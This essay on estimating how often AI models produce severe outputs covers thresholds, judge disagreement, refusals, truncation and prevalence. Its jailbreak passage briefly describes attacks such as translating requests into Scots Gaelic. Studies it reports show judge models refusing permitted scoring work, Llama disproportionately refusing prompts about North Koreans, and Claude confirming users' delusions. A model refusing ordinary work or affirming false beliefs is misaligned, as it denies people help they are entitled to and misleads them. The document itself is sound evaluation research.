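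Pooling two models' outputs only partly solves the problem. If each model supplies 1,000 outputs and the threshold marks the top 5% of all 2,000, the models might get rates of 3% and 7%. These rates show which model has more outputs near the top, but they will always average 5%, however much both models improve. Percentiles are useful for choosing test material, as the Swiss team did with its top 100 extracts. They can also measure change if the evaluator takes the 95th percentile of an old model's outputs and keeps that score as the threshold for new models. A new model with a rate of 2% would then reach this level less than half as often as the old model did, but that wouldn't show that either model is acceptable.

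Another option is to match the share of outputs that experts judge severe. Experts label a random sample of outputs, and the evaluator chooses the threshold that flags the same share of the sample. The 120 texts are unsuitable because they were spread evenly across the scores, not drawn at random. If the sample comes from the outputs under test, the labels already provide an estimate of the rate, and the threshold adds little. Matching is more useful when the evaluator sets the threshold on one set of outputs and keeps it for the next. It works poorly for rare outputs, since a random sample of 40 from a model with a 2% rate will contain fewer than one severe text on average.

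### One threshold, 880 raters

The same threshold can give very different results with different judges. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had language models rate the depression of 189 people from interview transcripts. The scores described the speakers' symptoms, not how distressing the transcripts were to read. Lin created 880 "raters" by combining 11 models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules, and compared their scores with the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, on which 10 or more is a positive screen.

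With the threshold at 10, the raters flagged from 0% to 100% of the participants, while 30% screened positive on the questionnaire. Many of the raters were poor, but 540 ranked people fairly well. At least 70% of the time, each of them scored a randomly chosen person who had screened positive above one who hadn't. Two of these 540 raters, picked at random, still disagreed on an average of 40% of participants.

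Most of this disagreement was about how many people to flag. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well. But in a group of 100 people with 30 positive screens, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the positive screens, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

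Lin then used 40 participants' questionnaire results to reset each rater's threshold, so that the rater flagged about the same share of the 40 as the questionnaire did. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. A rule based on linear regression reduced disagreement further, to 16%, but the median rater then found only 42% of the participants who screened positive. Agreement between raters is therefore not enough to show that a threshold is good.

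Recalibration couldn't remove the rest of the disagreement because moving a threshold doesn't change how a rater ranks people. Even when the better raters each had to flag the same number of people, they made different decisions about 18% of participants. This matters less for a tail rate, which depends on how many texts are above the threshold, not which ones. But the share flagged was typically wrong by 7 percentage points, and the error ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which 40 people supplied the labels. An error of that size would make a tail rate of 2% meaningless.

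The matched thresholds worked fairly well on 86 new interviews, flagging a median of 37% of people when the true share was 34%. Subtracting each rater's average error, as measured on the first set of interviews, worked worse and flagged only 23%. Lin used models with at most 21 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering, so the strongest current models may disagree less.

A rate can also look accurate when many individual decisions are wrong. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Portuguese essays and found that one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of them. After a correction based on 100 essays with human marks, the judge wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. It was still wrong about 26% of the essays, but the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the share that failed was only 6 percentage points too low.

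### Checking the order and checking the threshold

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) scored the severity of household hazards for robots, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Two language models rated each of 41 hazard types from 1 to 10, and their rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.94). The team averaged the ratings and divided them into four levels, starting at 1 (low), 4 (moderate), 7 (high) and 8.5 (severe). They made the top levels narrower partly because of how the scores were distributed and partly to separate the most extreme hazards.

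To check the levels, the team took 30 pairs of hazards from different levels and asked three colleagues which hazard in each pair was worse. The majority answer matched the levels in 28 pairs (93%). GPT-5.2 compared every possible pair from different levels, and its answers matched the levels in 84% of them.

These results support the order of the hazards but provide almost no evidence about the thresholds. If the top level had started at 8 or 9 instead of 8.5, most of the same pairs would still have been in the right order. To test the 8.5 threshold, the team would have had to show people single hazards from either side of it and ask whether each was severe. The lack of such a test matters little in *CAPSafe*, which presents its levels as relative and uses them to see whether models recognise worse hazards more reliably. It would matter if someone used the 8.5 threshold to report how often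 a robot does something severe.

### Different thresholds for different topics

One threshold may not suit every kind of text. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) has a separate severity scale for each of 11 topics, including self-harm, weapons and privacy, with levels from 0 (safe) to 4 (extreme risk). For privacy, an educational discussion of past data breaches is level 1, general methods of invading someone's privacy are level 2, and a text containing someone's actual identity number is level 3. For weapons, a graphic scene of their use is enough for level 3.

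Yin and colleagues intended the levels to let platforms choose different thresholds. A homework helper for children might block violence from level 1, for example, while a service for crime novelists might allow it up to level 3. The team faced a similar choice when training their own moderation model, and they left out level 1 texts. Adding these as examples of unsafe content had improved the model's results on their own test but worsened them on other tests, possibly because other policies consider such texts safe.

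Moderation tools that only label a text safe or unsafe also have a severity threshold, even if nobody has stated it. WildGuard, for example, flagged 6.5% of the level 1 texts, 50% of level 2 and 86% of level 3, which puts its effective threshold at around level 2. Changing the confidence required to flag a text may not move this threshold up or down in severity, because in two similar tools that Yin and colleagues examined, the probability of "unsafe" was only weakly related to the severity level.

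Separate thresholds require more judgments, and people don't always agree on those judgments. When annotators assigned levels to 200 of the texts, their agreement was 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Separate thresholds also make the overall rate depend on the mix of topics, so a model's rate could fall just because a new test has fewer prompts about a topic with a strict threshold. Evaluators should report each topic's threshold and rate.

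### A small shift that reverses the result

Suppose two models each write 1,000 replies to people waiting for medical results, and the evaluator counts how many reach each of six possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 (6.1%) | 33 (3.3%) |
| 2.5 | 42 (4.2%) | 29 (2.9%) |
| 2.9 | 28 (2.8%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| 3.1 | 21 (2.1%) | 24 (2.4%) |
| 3.5 | 11 (1.1%) | 21 (2.1%) |
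| 4.0 | 3 (0.3%) | 17 (1.7%) |

Model A has more replies counted as severe than model B at a threshold of 2.9, but fewer at 3.1. A judge would pick a text scored 3.1 as worse than one scored 2.9 only 55% of the time, so there is little basis for choosing one threshold over the other. The differences between the models at both thresholds are also small enough to be due to chance, even before allowing for scoring errors near the threshold.

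The full table is much more informative than either row because it shows that model A produces moderately bad replies more often, while model B produces very bad ones more often. The gaps at 2.0 and 4.0 are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Which model is safer depends on how much more harmful a reply at 4 is than a reply at 2, and the rates at these thresholds don't measure that. If one model had the higher rate in every row, the choice of threshold would affect the size of the difference but not the order of the models.

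### What to report

The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results, because someone who had already seen this table could make either model look better by choosing 2.9 or 3.1. A common practice in education, which Zieky and Perie favour, is to show judges how many students would pass under their provisional mark and let them reconsider. Doing this in a test meant to measure a rate would let the result influence the threshold. The panel can still check its provisional threshold by applying it to outputs from models that are not being tested.

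A dated record should give the method, the experts' qualifications and instructions, each expert's threshold, and the reason for any later change. Zieky and Perie advise documenting the process as if someone will have to reconstruct and defend all of it. Later tests should use the frozen anchors to carry over the same threshold, since a new panel might choose a different one.

Readers also need to see a few texts from just above the threshold and a few from just below, so they can decide whether they would set it in the same place. If the texts are too harmful to publish, the evaluator can describe them and give vetted researchers access to the originals.

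The report should give the tail rate over a range of thresholds, at least from the lowest to the highest that the experts chose. If their choices ran from 2.5 to 3.5, the evaluator would report a rate of 1.1% to 4.2% for model A and 2.1% to 2.9% for model B, and add that neither model has the lower rate at every threshold in the range.

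## Refused, cut-off and unjudged outputs

Evaluators use a threshold to decide which scored outputs count as severe, but some outputs never get a usable score. The target model may refuse the request, hit the token cap mid-reply or return nothing, and the judge may decline to assess the reply. Evaluators often drop these cases before calculating the rate of severe outputs. Losing 4% of outputs has little effect on a test where the model gets 80% of answers right, but if only 1% of outputs are severe, the lost outputs outnumber the severe ones by about four to one.

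Each case can be a real observation or missing data, depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

| What happened | A real observation if the question is | Missing data if the question is |
|---|---|---|
| The target model refuses | what users receive | what the model would have written without refusing |
| The output reaches the token cap | what users receive from a product with the same cap | how severe the finished text would have been |
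| Hidden reasoning uses up the cap, so the output is empty | how often users of such a product get nothing | how severe the answer would have been |
| The judge refuses | how reliable the judge is | how severe the output is |

When the judge refuses to rate a text, the rating is always missing data in a study of the target model. The target model still wrote the text, which may be very harmful, and a user would still receive it.

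### When the target model refuses

If an evaluation measures what users receive, a refusal counts as a complete output. Refusals are usually not severe, but the judge should still score them, because a curt "I can't discuss this" could hurt someone who has just said they want to die.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gave refusals a fixed score. They were measuring jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and they scored how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful aim:

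score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. A refusal and an answer with no specific or convincing content both score 0, which is reasonable for this purpose because neither is any use to the attacker. The score also avoids treating every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. On 1,361 responses that people had rated from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the new score.

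Other studies need to treat refusals as missing answers. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026), language models filled in a personality questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 refused 37 of 1,500 items (2.5%) when it had no assigned personality. The team left these items blank, because refusing a question about anxiety isn't the same as answering "not at all anxious". They also discarded any questionnaire with too many blanks for one trait, which removed 5 of the 15 despite the low refusal rate.

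Lin and Lensenmayer, whose benchmark compares translations, count a refused or empty translation as a loss for the model that should have produced it. If the judge refuses, they leave the comparison out, so neither side gains. Severity studies can treat judge refusals the same way, but it is better to compare a tested model's refusals like any other text. The milder text loses a severity comparison, so an automatic loss would make every refusal the mildest text in the set, even a cruel one.

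Discarding refusals can hide differences in how a model treats groups of people. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested for bias rather than severity in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They collected 720 responses from three small models to questions about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, such as whether to help one of them find housing. All 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1, which refused 101 of 120 prompts about North Koreans and 53 of 120 about Americans. An audit that dropped refusals, as is common, would have missed this difference.

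Adding the refusals back made the comparison worse because the two judges that could distinguish between responses found almost nothing wrong with a polite refusal. On one set of prompts, the Mistral judge flagged responses about North Koreans 5.0 times as often as responses about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 3.8 times as often when they were included. The group that Llama refused more often therefore appeared to be treated more fairly.

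A model that politely refused every request would have a tail rate of about zero. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the scores for the answers. In a severity test, this means reporting the refusal rate for each topic next to the tail rate, so that readers can see whether a low tail rate comes from gentle answers or frequent refusals.

Refusals are also hard to count automatically. Kashif and colleagues used a filter that searched for phrases such as "I can't". Its original version missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. It also wrongly flagged four substantive answers that included such a phrase. The second mistake is more serious in a severity study. A reply might begin "I can't give medical advice" and go on to describe how the person may die. Discarding it as a refusal would remove one of the worst outputs in the test.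 Kashif and colleagues suggest a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. The judge should score the whole of such a response.

An evaluator can't tell from a refusal how severe the text would have been if the model had answered, which matters if users might find ways round the refusals. A jailbreak may produce an answer, but it may not be the one the model would otherwise have written. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable as well as more compliant.

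### Truncation as censoring

A truncated output is what statisticians call right-censored. The evaluator knows that the finished text would have been longer than the cap, but not how it would have ended. Similarly, if an engineer stops a light bulb test after 1,000 hours, the bulbs still burning would have lasted longer than that, but the engineer can't say how much longer.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this idea to answers to maths questions. By any given length, an answer has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished. The accuracy of the finished answers is

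accuracy at cap c = R(c) / (R(c) + W(c))

where R(c) and W(c) are the shares of all answers that finish right and wrong within *c* tokens. Raising the cap adds new answers to both, so each cap gives the accuracy of a different group of answers. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B answered the same question correctly in 1,478 tokens, incorrectly in 3,032, and a third time was still calculating at the cap of 4,096. With a cap of 2,000, all the finished answers would have been right. With a cap of 3,500, half would have been.

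The same formula applies to severity if R and W stand for severe and non-severe replies. A low cap makes a model look safer if its worst replies are long and detailed, because the cap removes them, but more dangerous if its worst replies are short and brusque. Jiang and colleagues' statistical model can predict results at any cap up to the one they used, but not at higher ones.

The cap on output length can change results substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which accuracy was 51.6% with a cap of 256 tokens, which truncated 59.2% of outputs, and 92.0% with a cap of 512 tokens, which truncated 3.0%. Only 40.8% of outputs finished within 256 tokens, which is less than the 51.6% accuracy, so some truncated outputs must already have contained the right answer. A truncated reply can likewise contain severe text before the cutoff.

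How much a cut-off output shows about the severity of the full text depends on how severity is defined. If a text is as severe as its worst passage, its severity cannot fall as the text gets longer. The severity of the cut-off output is then a lower bound for the full text, and an output that has already crossed the threshold will stay above it however it ends.

If severity means the effect of the whole text, the missing part of a cut-off output could raise or lower the score. A reply to someone waiting for a medical result might stop after "Only one in five people with this survive." The next sentence could have been "But those figures are from the 1970s, and nearly everyone recovers now", or a description of a patient's final weeks.

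Truncated text can look more harmful than the full answer. Researchers claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got harmful answers from GPT-4 43% of the time, and their example was a truncated output that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers contained nothing anyone could use. Truncated text can also look safer than it should. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, doesn't give a model credit for safe behaviour if its response avoids harm only because it is incomplete or incoherent.

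### A cap that affects one language more than another

A token cap allows different amounts of text depending on the language and the model. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models questions in English and Norwegian and requested answers in one language or the other. Of the 1,400 planned responses, content filters blocked 26, all to Norwegian prompts. A later check found 110 that ended without final punctuation, 69% of them in Norwegian. The 110 included 58 Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions and 13 or 14 English answers to English questions.

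Three of the five models had a cap of 1,000 tokens. Norwegian answers had fewer words than English ones but more tokens, averaging about 804 compared with 614, because Norwegian words tend to break into more tokens. The cap would therefore have cut off Norwegian answers more often, which could distort a comparison of severity between the languages.

The figure of 110 is an estimate because the team didn't record why each output stopped. A finished answer can end with an unpunctuated list item, and a truncated one can happen to end at a full stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had a cap of 2,000 tokens, but its English answers to English questions averaged only 171 words, so some of its 21 unpunctuated answers had probably finished normally.

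Truncation also varies between models. In *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, a cap of 7,168 tokens cut off 12% to 13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs but none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini wrote two to three times as much as the other models and sometimes repeated itself until it reached the cap. The study excluded all truncated outputs, which gave Gemini a smaller sample and left out its longest outputs. A severity study that did the same could exclude the replies in which a model had lost control of its output.

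### Empty outputs

Before they answer, many current models write out reasoning that the user doesn't see. If the token cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning can use up all the tokens, leaving none for the answer. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), this happened in 42 of 234 outputs (18%) under a cap of 1,536 tokens, and in 36% to 50% of outputs in an earlier set of tests with the same cap.

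An empty output contains no severe passage, so a script that doesn't check for empty outputs will count it as harmless. It gives even less information than a truncated reply, because the answer hadn't begun. *The Copy Ceiling* recommends detecting empty outputs explicitly and reporting their frequency as a separate result, since users of a product with the same cap would also get nothing. The results for the remaining outputs then describe the quality of the answers that were given.

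One remedy for cut-off outputs is to make the model answer. When a model ran out of tokens while reasoning about a medical case, *CaseScope* (2026) added a sentence to its reasoning saying that time was short and it had to answer now, then allowed up to 512 more tokens. This works well for a diagnosis, which has a right answer. For severity, the evaluator would be scoring text written under artificial time pressure, and nobody knows whether that makes it more or less severe. Evaluators should therefore count forced answers separately unless the product uses the same method.

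### When the judge refuses

Safety training can stop a language model that acts as a judge from assessing disturbing text. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), the judge refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese test. The software returned each refusal as an ordinary response instead of an error, so the average covered only four questions. The team had to correct eight earlier reports.

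Judges can also refuse much less alarming material. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 models judge which of two passages was more relevant to a question about COVID-19. One version of Claude Sonnet declined 25% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5%, and the other 23 models never did. A further 22% of Sonnet's responses contained no readable verdict, and the study recorded these separately from refusals. This is sensible because a better parsing script or a higher limit on the judge's output length may recover an unreadable verdict, while a refusal usually requires another judge.

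Judge refusals are especially harmful to a tail estimate because they are probably most common for the worst texts. When models summarised the Swiss court extracts, their refusals and warnings clustered among the most severe extracts. Judging is a different task, but it requires the model to read the same material. If a judge refuses to rate the worst 1% of outputs and the evaluator drops them, the estimated tail rate could fall to almost zero.

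When a judge refuses in a study based on comparisons, the study loses that comparison but may still be able to score the output from its other comparisons. If the judge refuses eight of a text's 12 comparisons with evenly matched texts of known severity, the standard error of the text's score rises from 0.58 to 1.0. If the judge refuses whenever both texts are extreme, most of an extreme text's remaining comparisons will be with much milder texts, which provide little information about how severe it is.

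### Bounds for 1,000 requests

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 requests to a model. The model finishes 900 replies, 9 of which are severe, and refuses 60 requests. The other 40 replies reach the token cap, and one of them is already severe.

Dividing 9 by 900 gives a rate of 1.0%, but this describes only the finished replies. To describe all the requests, the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest rates that the data allow. Let *n* be the number of requests, *s* the number of outputs known to be severe, and *u* the number that might or might not be:

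lowest rate = s / n

highest rate = (s + u) / n

If the refusals are non-severe and severity means the worst passage, then *s* is 10 and *u* is the other 39 truncated replies.

| How the evaluator counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished replies only | 9/900 = 1.0% | 9/900 = 1.0% |
| All requests, with refusals as non-severe | 10/1,000 = 1.0% | 49/1,000 = 4.9% |
| All requests, with refusals as unknown | 10/1,000 = 1.0% | 109/1,000 = 10.9% |

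The finished replies alone give a rate at the very bottom of the possible range, and that figure doesn't show that the true rate could be almost five times as high. If severity means the effect of the whole text, even the truncated reply that was already severe might not have been severe with a better ending, so the lower bound falls to 0.9%.

Unlike the 4.9%, the 10.9% is the highest the rate could have been if the model had answered every request. An evaluator measuring what users receive should leave it out, because the 60 users received refusals.

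Judge refusals widen the range further. If the judge had refused to assess 10 non-severe replies among the 891 finished ones, the highest rate in the second row would rise from 4.9% to 5.9%.

Bounds also show when a comparison between models is inconclusive. In the earlier example of two models that each wrote 1,000 replies, model A's rate at a threshold of 4.0 was 0.3% and model B's was 1.7%. If 20 of model A's replies that scored below 4.0 had been cut off, its rate could be as high as 2.3%, and it would be unclear which model was worse.

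The upper bound assumes that every unknown reply is severe, which is usually far-fetched. It helps to calculate how many would have to be severe to change the conclusion. For the rate to reach 2%, 10 of the 39 unknown replies (26%) would have to be severe, whereas only 1% of the finished replies are. Readers who know what the truncated replies look like can judge whether this is plausible.

### Narrowing the range

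The easiest remedy is to record why each output stopped. Most software returns a stop reason, such as "length" for an output that reached the cap. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who say they intend to treat themselves, stored the stop reason for every request. It kept truncated outputs in the main analysis, then repeated the analysis without them to see whether the results changed.

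A recorded stop reason is a more reliable sign of whether an output was cut off than the text is. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a model that left its reasoning unfinished in 55.1% of its responses to one set of maths problems. Only 0.4% of the responses had reached the length limit. In the other unfinished responses, the model had stopped early, so raising the limit wouldn't have helped.

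When outputs reach the token cap, the obvious response is to raise it. Menezes and colleagues found that a cap of 512 tokens truncated up to 32% of outputs, so they generated all five models' answers again with a cap of 1,024. Repeating the whole test is better than repeating only the truncated replies, because a model's answers vary in length and a second attempt at the same prompt may be short and mild. An evaluator who keeps the old cap and retries each truncated reply until one fits will end up with no replies longer than that cap.

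A better option, where the software allows it, is to give the model its truncated reply and let it continue. Suppose the evaluator does this with all 40 truncated replies in the example. 36 finish, and 3 of those are severe, including the one that was severe already. The other 4 reach the higher cap without a severe passage. The rate is now between 12 and 16 in 1,000, so the range has narrowed from 1.0–4.9% to 1.2–1.6%.

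Some outputs would never finish, however high the token cap. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, Qwen3.8-27B reached a cap of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs, and still reached a cap of 250,000 in 124. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 responses reached 65,536 tokens, but at least 25 of those ended in exact repetition. If a reply has repeated the same harmless paragraph for thousands of tokens, it is reasonable to assume that the rest would be no worse. This isn't certain, since a few of the responses that finished normally had repeated themselves first.

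Changing the sampling settings can get a model out of a loop. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) reports 27 empty outputs from 1,500 requests to a model set to choose the most likely words. When those requests were rerun with more randomness, 25 finished. The paper excludes the other two, gives the reason, and checks that its conclusions hold without any of the 27. A severity study would need the same check, because more randomness can also change how often a model writes something severe.

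Another approach is to compare all the texts at equal length, for example by judging only the first 300 words of each reply. Replies that reached the cap after 300 words then count as complete observations, and the judge can't favour a text for being longer. Counting words rather than tokens avoids differences between tokenisers, although words aren't perfectly comparable across languages either. The resulting tail rate covers only the first 300 words, so it misses anything severe that comes later. Judging the same replies at 100, 200 and 300 words shows whether the rate is still rising, in which case the full replies are probably worse.

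If a judge refuses to assess some outputs, a second judge can assess them. As with any change of judge, the second judge should also assess the anchors and a sample of outputs that the first judge scored. A person may have to assess outputs that both models decline.

Weighting uses the outputs that have scores to stand in for similar ones that don't. Suppose 800 of the 940 requests that the model didn't refuse concern everyday matters, and 790 of the replies finish, 4 of them severe. The other 140 concern medical results, and 110 of the replies finish, 5 of them severe. If the truncated replies on each topic are severe as often as the finished ones, the expected number of severe replies is

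800 × 4/790 + 140 × 5/110 = 4.1 + 6.4 = 10.4

or 1.04% of all 1,000 requests. Without separating the topics, the same calculation would give 940 × 9/900 = 9.4, or 0.94%. Weighting corrects for the fact that medical replies were truncated more often. It doesn't correct for any tendency of long medical replies to be more severe than short ones, and the finished replies can't fully show whether that tendency continues beyond the cap. A weighted estimate is therefore useful next to the bounds but shouldn't replace them.

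The evaluator should decide how to count refused, truncated, empty and unjudged outputs before seeing the results, as with the threshold, and publish the number of each, along with the number of finished outputs, for each model and topic. Anyone who would treat the refusals or truncated replies differently can then recalculate the rate.

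## How a tail rate differs from prevalence

The tail rate is the number of severe outputs divided by the total number of outputs, under the conditions of the test. To calculate it, an evaluator first decides how to count refusals and cut-off replies. Prevalence is the share of a defined real population that has some property in a stated period. For example, "2% of the replies to our 50 test prompts were severe" is a tail rate, while "1 in 5,000 of the chatbot's conversations in March contained a severe reply" is a prevalence.

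When prevalence counts outputs, both figures are weighted averages over prompts:

tail rate = sum over prompts x of q(x) × r_test(x)

prevalence = sum over prompts x of d(x) × r_use(x)

For a prompt x, q(x) is its share of the test, d(x) is its share of real use, and r(x) is the chance that the model's output for x is severe, either under the test settings or in the product.

Evaluators usually choose test prompts that are very different from those in real use, because ordinary prompts seldom produce anything severe. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators write 1,250 prompts to cover four levels of severity in hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Some harm appeared in 11.3% of the models' responses, and 0.6% reached the highest level, but the team warns that these figures don't estimate how common harm is in natural traffic.

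Settings also affect the tail rate. A product may add instructions, filters or hidden reasoning that the test lacks, or use a different temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose a model has two possible next tokens and picks the harmful one 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9,801, so the harmful token becomes about 100 times rarer.

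### Outputs, conversations and users

Suppose a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a severe output. The chance of getting at least one in *n* samples is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each output from a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being severe, the chance of seeing at least one severe output is about 1% with 100 samples and 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, with 10,000. An evaluator who reports the share of prompts that "can produce" a severe output will therefore get a higher figure by sampling more, although the model and its rate per output haven't changed.

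The share of replies that are severe also differs from the share of conversations that contain one. If 0.1% of replies are severe and each conversation has 20 replies, about 2% of conversations contain at least one severe reply, provided that severe replies occur independently. If they tend to cluster in the same conversations, fewer conversations contain one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages.

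| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The suicide figures aren't fully comparable. The one for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, and the one for messages also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.)

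Two averages link the columns:

share of users = share of messages × messages per user / flagged messages per flagged user

For psychosis or mania, the share of users flagged is about seven times the share of messages flagged. If the average user sent 21 messages that week, each flagged user would have sent about three flagged messages on average. The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 15.

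Weekly figures don't convert directly into yearly ones either. If the same people use ChatGPT all year and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15% (the same people show signs every week) to 7.8% (nobody shows signs in more than one week).

These estimates count people who may be in distress, many of whom presumably receive a good reply. OpenAI tested the replies separately on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 9% of the new GPT-5 model's replies fell short of OpenAI's standards. Multiplying that 9% by the 0.05% of messages would not give the prevalence of bad replies, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI says the test's error rates don't represent average traffic.

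Tests and real use can also give different estimates of how much a model has improved. On OpenAI's test of other mental health conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8% between two versions of GPT-5, a drop of 89%. OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% for challenging mental health conversations in real traffic.

After choosing a unit, an evaluator still has to choose which units to include. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. They looked for conversations in which a user brought up suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources, and clinicians confirmed three. That is 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that a language-model judge had flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that Ash's safety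 classifier had missed. The 0.015% figure is the closest to a prevalence, but measuring how Ash treats people at risk requires a denominator made up of people at risk.

### Distress elicited from Gemma

The study of frustrated language models by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders shows how much a tail rate can depend on the test. They sampled each model about 4,000 times at a temperature of 1, with hidden reasoning switched off where possible. Half the samples came from three-turn conversations about an impossible number puzzle. The rest came from conversations that varied the question, the number of turns or the tone of the rejections, which ranged from "No, that's not right" to insults. A reply counted as highly frustrated if the judge scored it at least 5 out of 10.

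Gemma 3 27B averaged 35% across the tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced text berating itself, but its output never became incoherent, as Gemma's did. The table shows how Gemma's rate varied across conditions.

| Conditions | Gemma outputs scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|
| Impossible puzzle, eight turns, every answer rejected | over 70% |
| Impossible puzzle, fifth turn, Gemma's earlier replies hidden from it | about 14% |
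| Impossible puzzle, three turns, with reassuring messages added | 10.5% |
| Impossible puzzle, "Okay" or "Go on" in place of each rejection | close to 0% |

The eight-turn results are strong evidence that Gemma expresses frustration more readily under repeated rejection than the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models do. A gap between 70% and 1% on the same prompts is too large to be chance. A second judge's scores for 260 of the responses also mostly agreed with the first judge's (correlation 0.79).

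These results imply much less about ordinary use, where few people set an impossible puzzle and reject the answer seven times. When Soligo and colleagues used questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, no model scored 5 or above until the third turn, after two rejections. Converting the 70% into a contribution to prevalence would require knowing what share of real conversations resemble the test, which Soligo and colleagues didn't measure. If the share were 1 in 1,000, those conversations would add about 0.07 percentage points.

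Even the 35% depends on how the tests are weighted. The eight-turn conversations make up 5% of the samples, so a 70% rate on them adds 3.5 percentage points to the rate across all samples, but 14 points to an average that counts each of the five kinds of test equally. An earlier version of the study, *Gemma Needs Therapy*, reports that its training fix reduced highly frustrated responses from 24.7% to 0.6%. The later version reports a reduction from 35% to 0.3%. A change in the tasks, weights or scoring could explain the difference between 24.7% and 35%.

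The length of the test is also a choice. In *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Shah continued the rejections for 20 turns. Results also go out of date. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4 and found far less frustration than in Gemma 3, though slightly more than in other models.

### Rates from real conversations

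Anthropic has looked for a similar property in real use, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which reports tests of the model before release. The company screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model for Claude expressing any sign of distress, and flagged 1,382 (0.55%). The most common cause was repeated requests for harmful content. Another was failure at technical tasks, often with an increasingly frustrated user, so the trigger in the Gemma tests also occurs in real use.

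Gemma's 35% and Claude's 0.55% aren't directly comparable, so their ratio doesn't show that Gemma is 64 times as prone to distress. Anthropic counted any sign of distress in a whole conversation, while Soligo and colleagues counted only strong expressions of it, and in most of Anthropic's conversations users weren't trying to provoke Claude. The 0.55% is also the share that passed an automated screen, which will have made some mistakes.

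*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for harm to users' grasp of reality in 1.5 million real Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe. "Severe reality distortion potential" means, for example, that Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

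That figure estimates prevalence, because the conversations are a random sample of one product's use in one week. It measures the potential for distortion, not its effect. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since people often don't realise they have been misled or don't come back to say so.

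With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error alone would put the severe rate between about 0.072% and 0.080%. The classifiers' errors probably add much more uncertainty. The screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and if it missed severe cases at the same rate, the true rate should be about 0.084%. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

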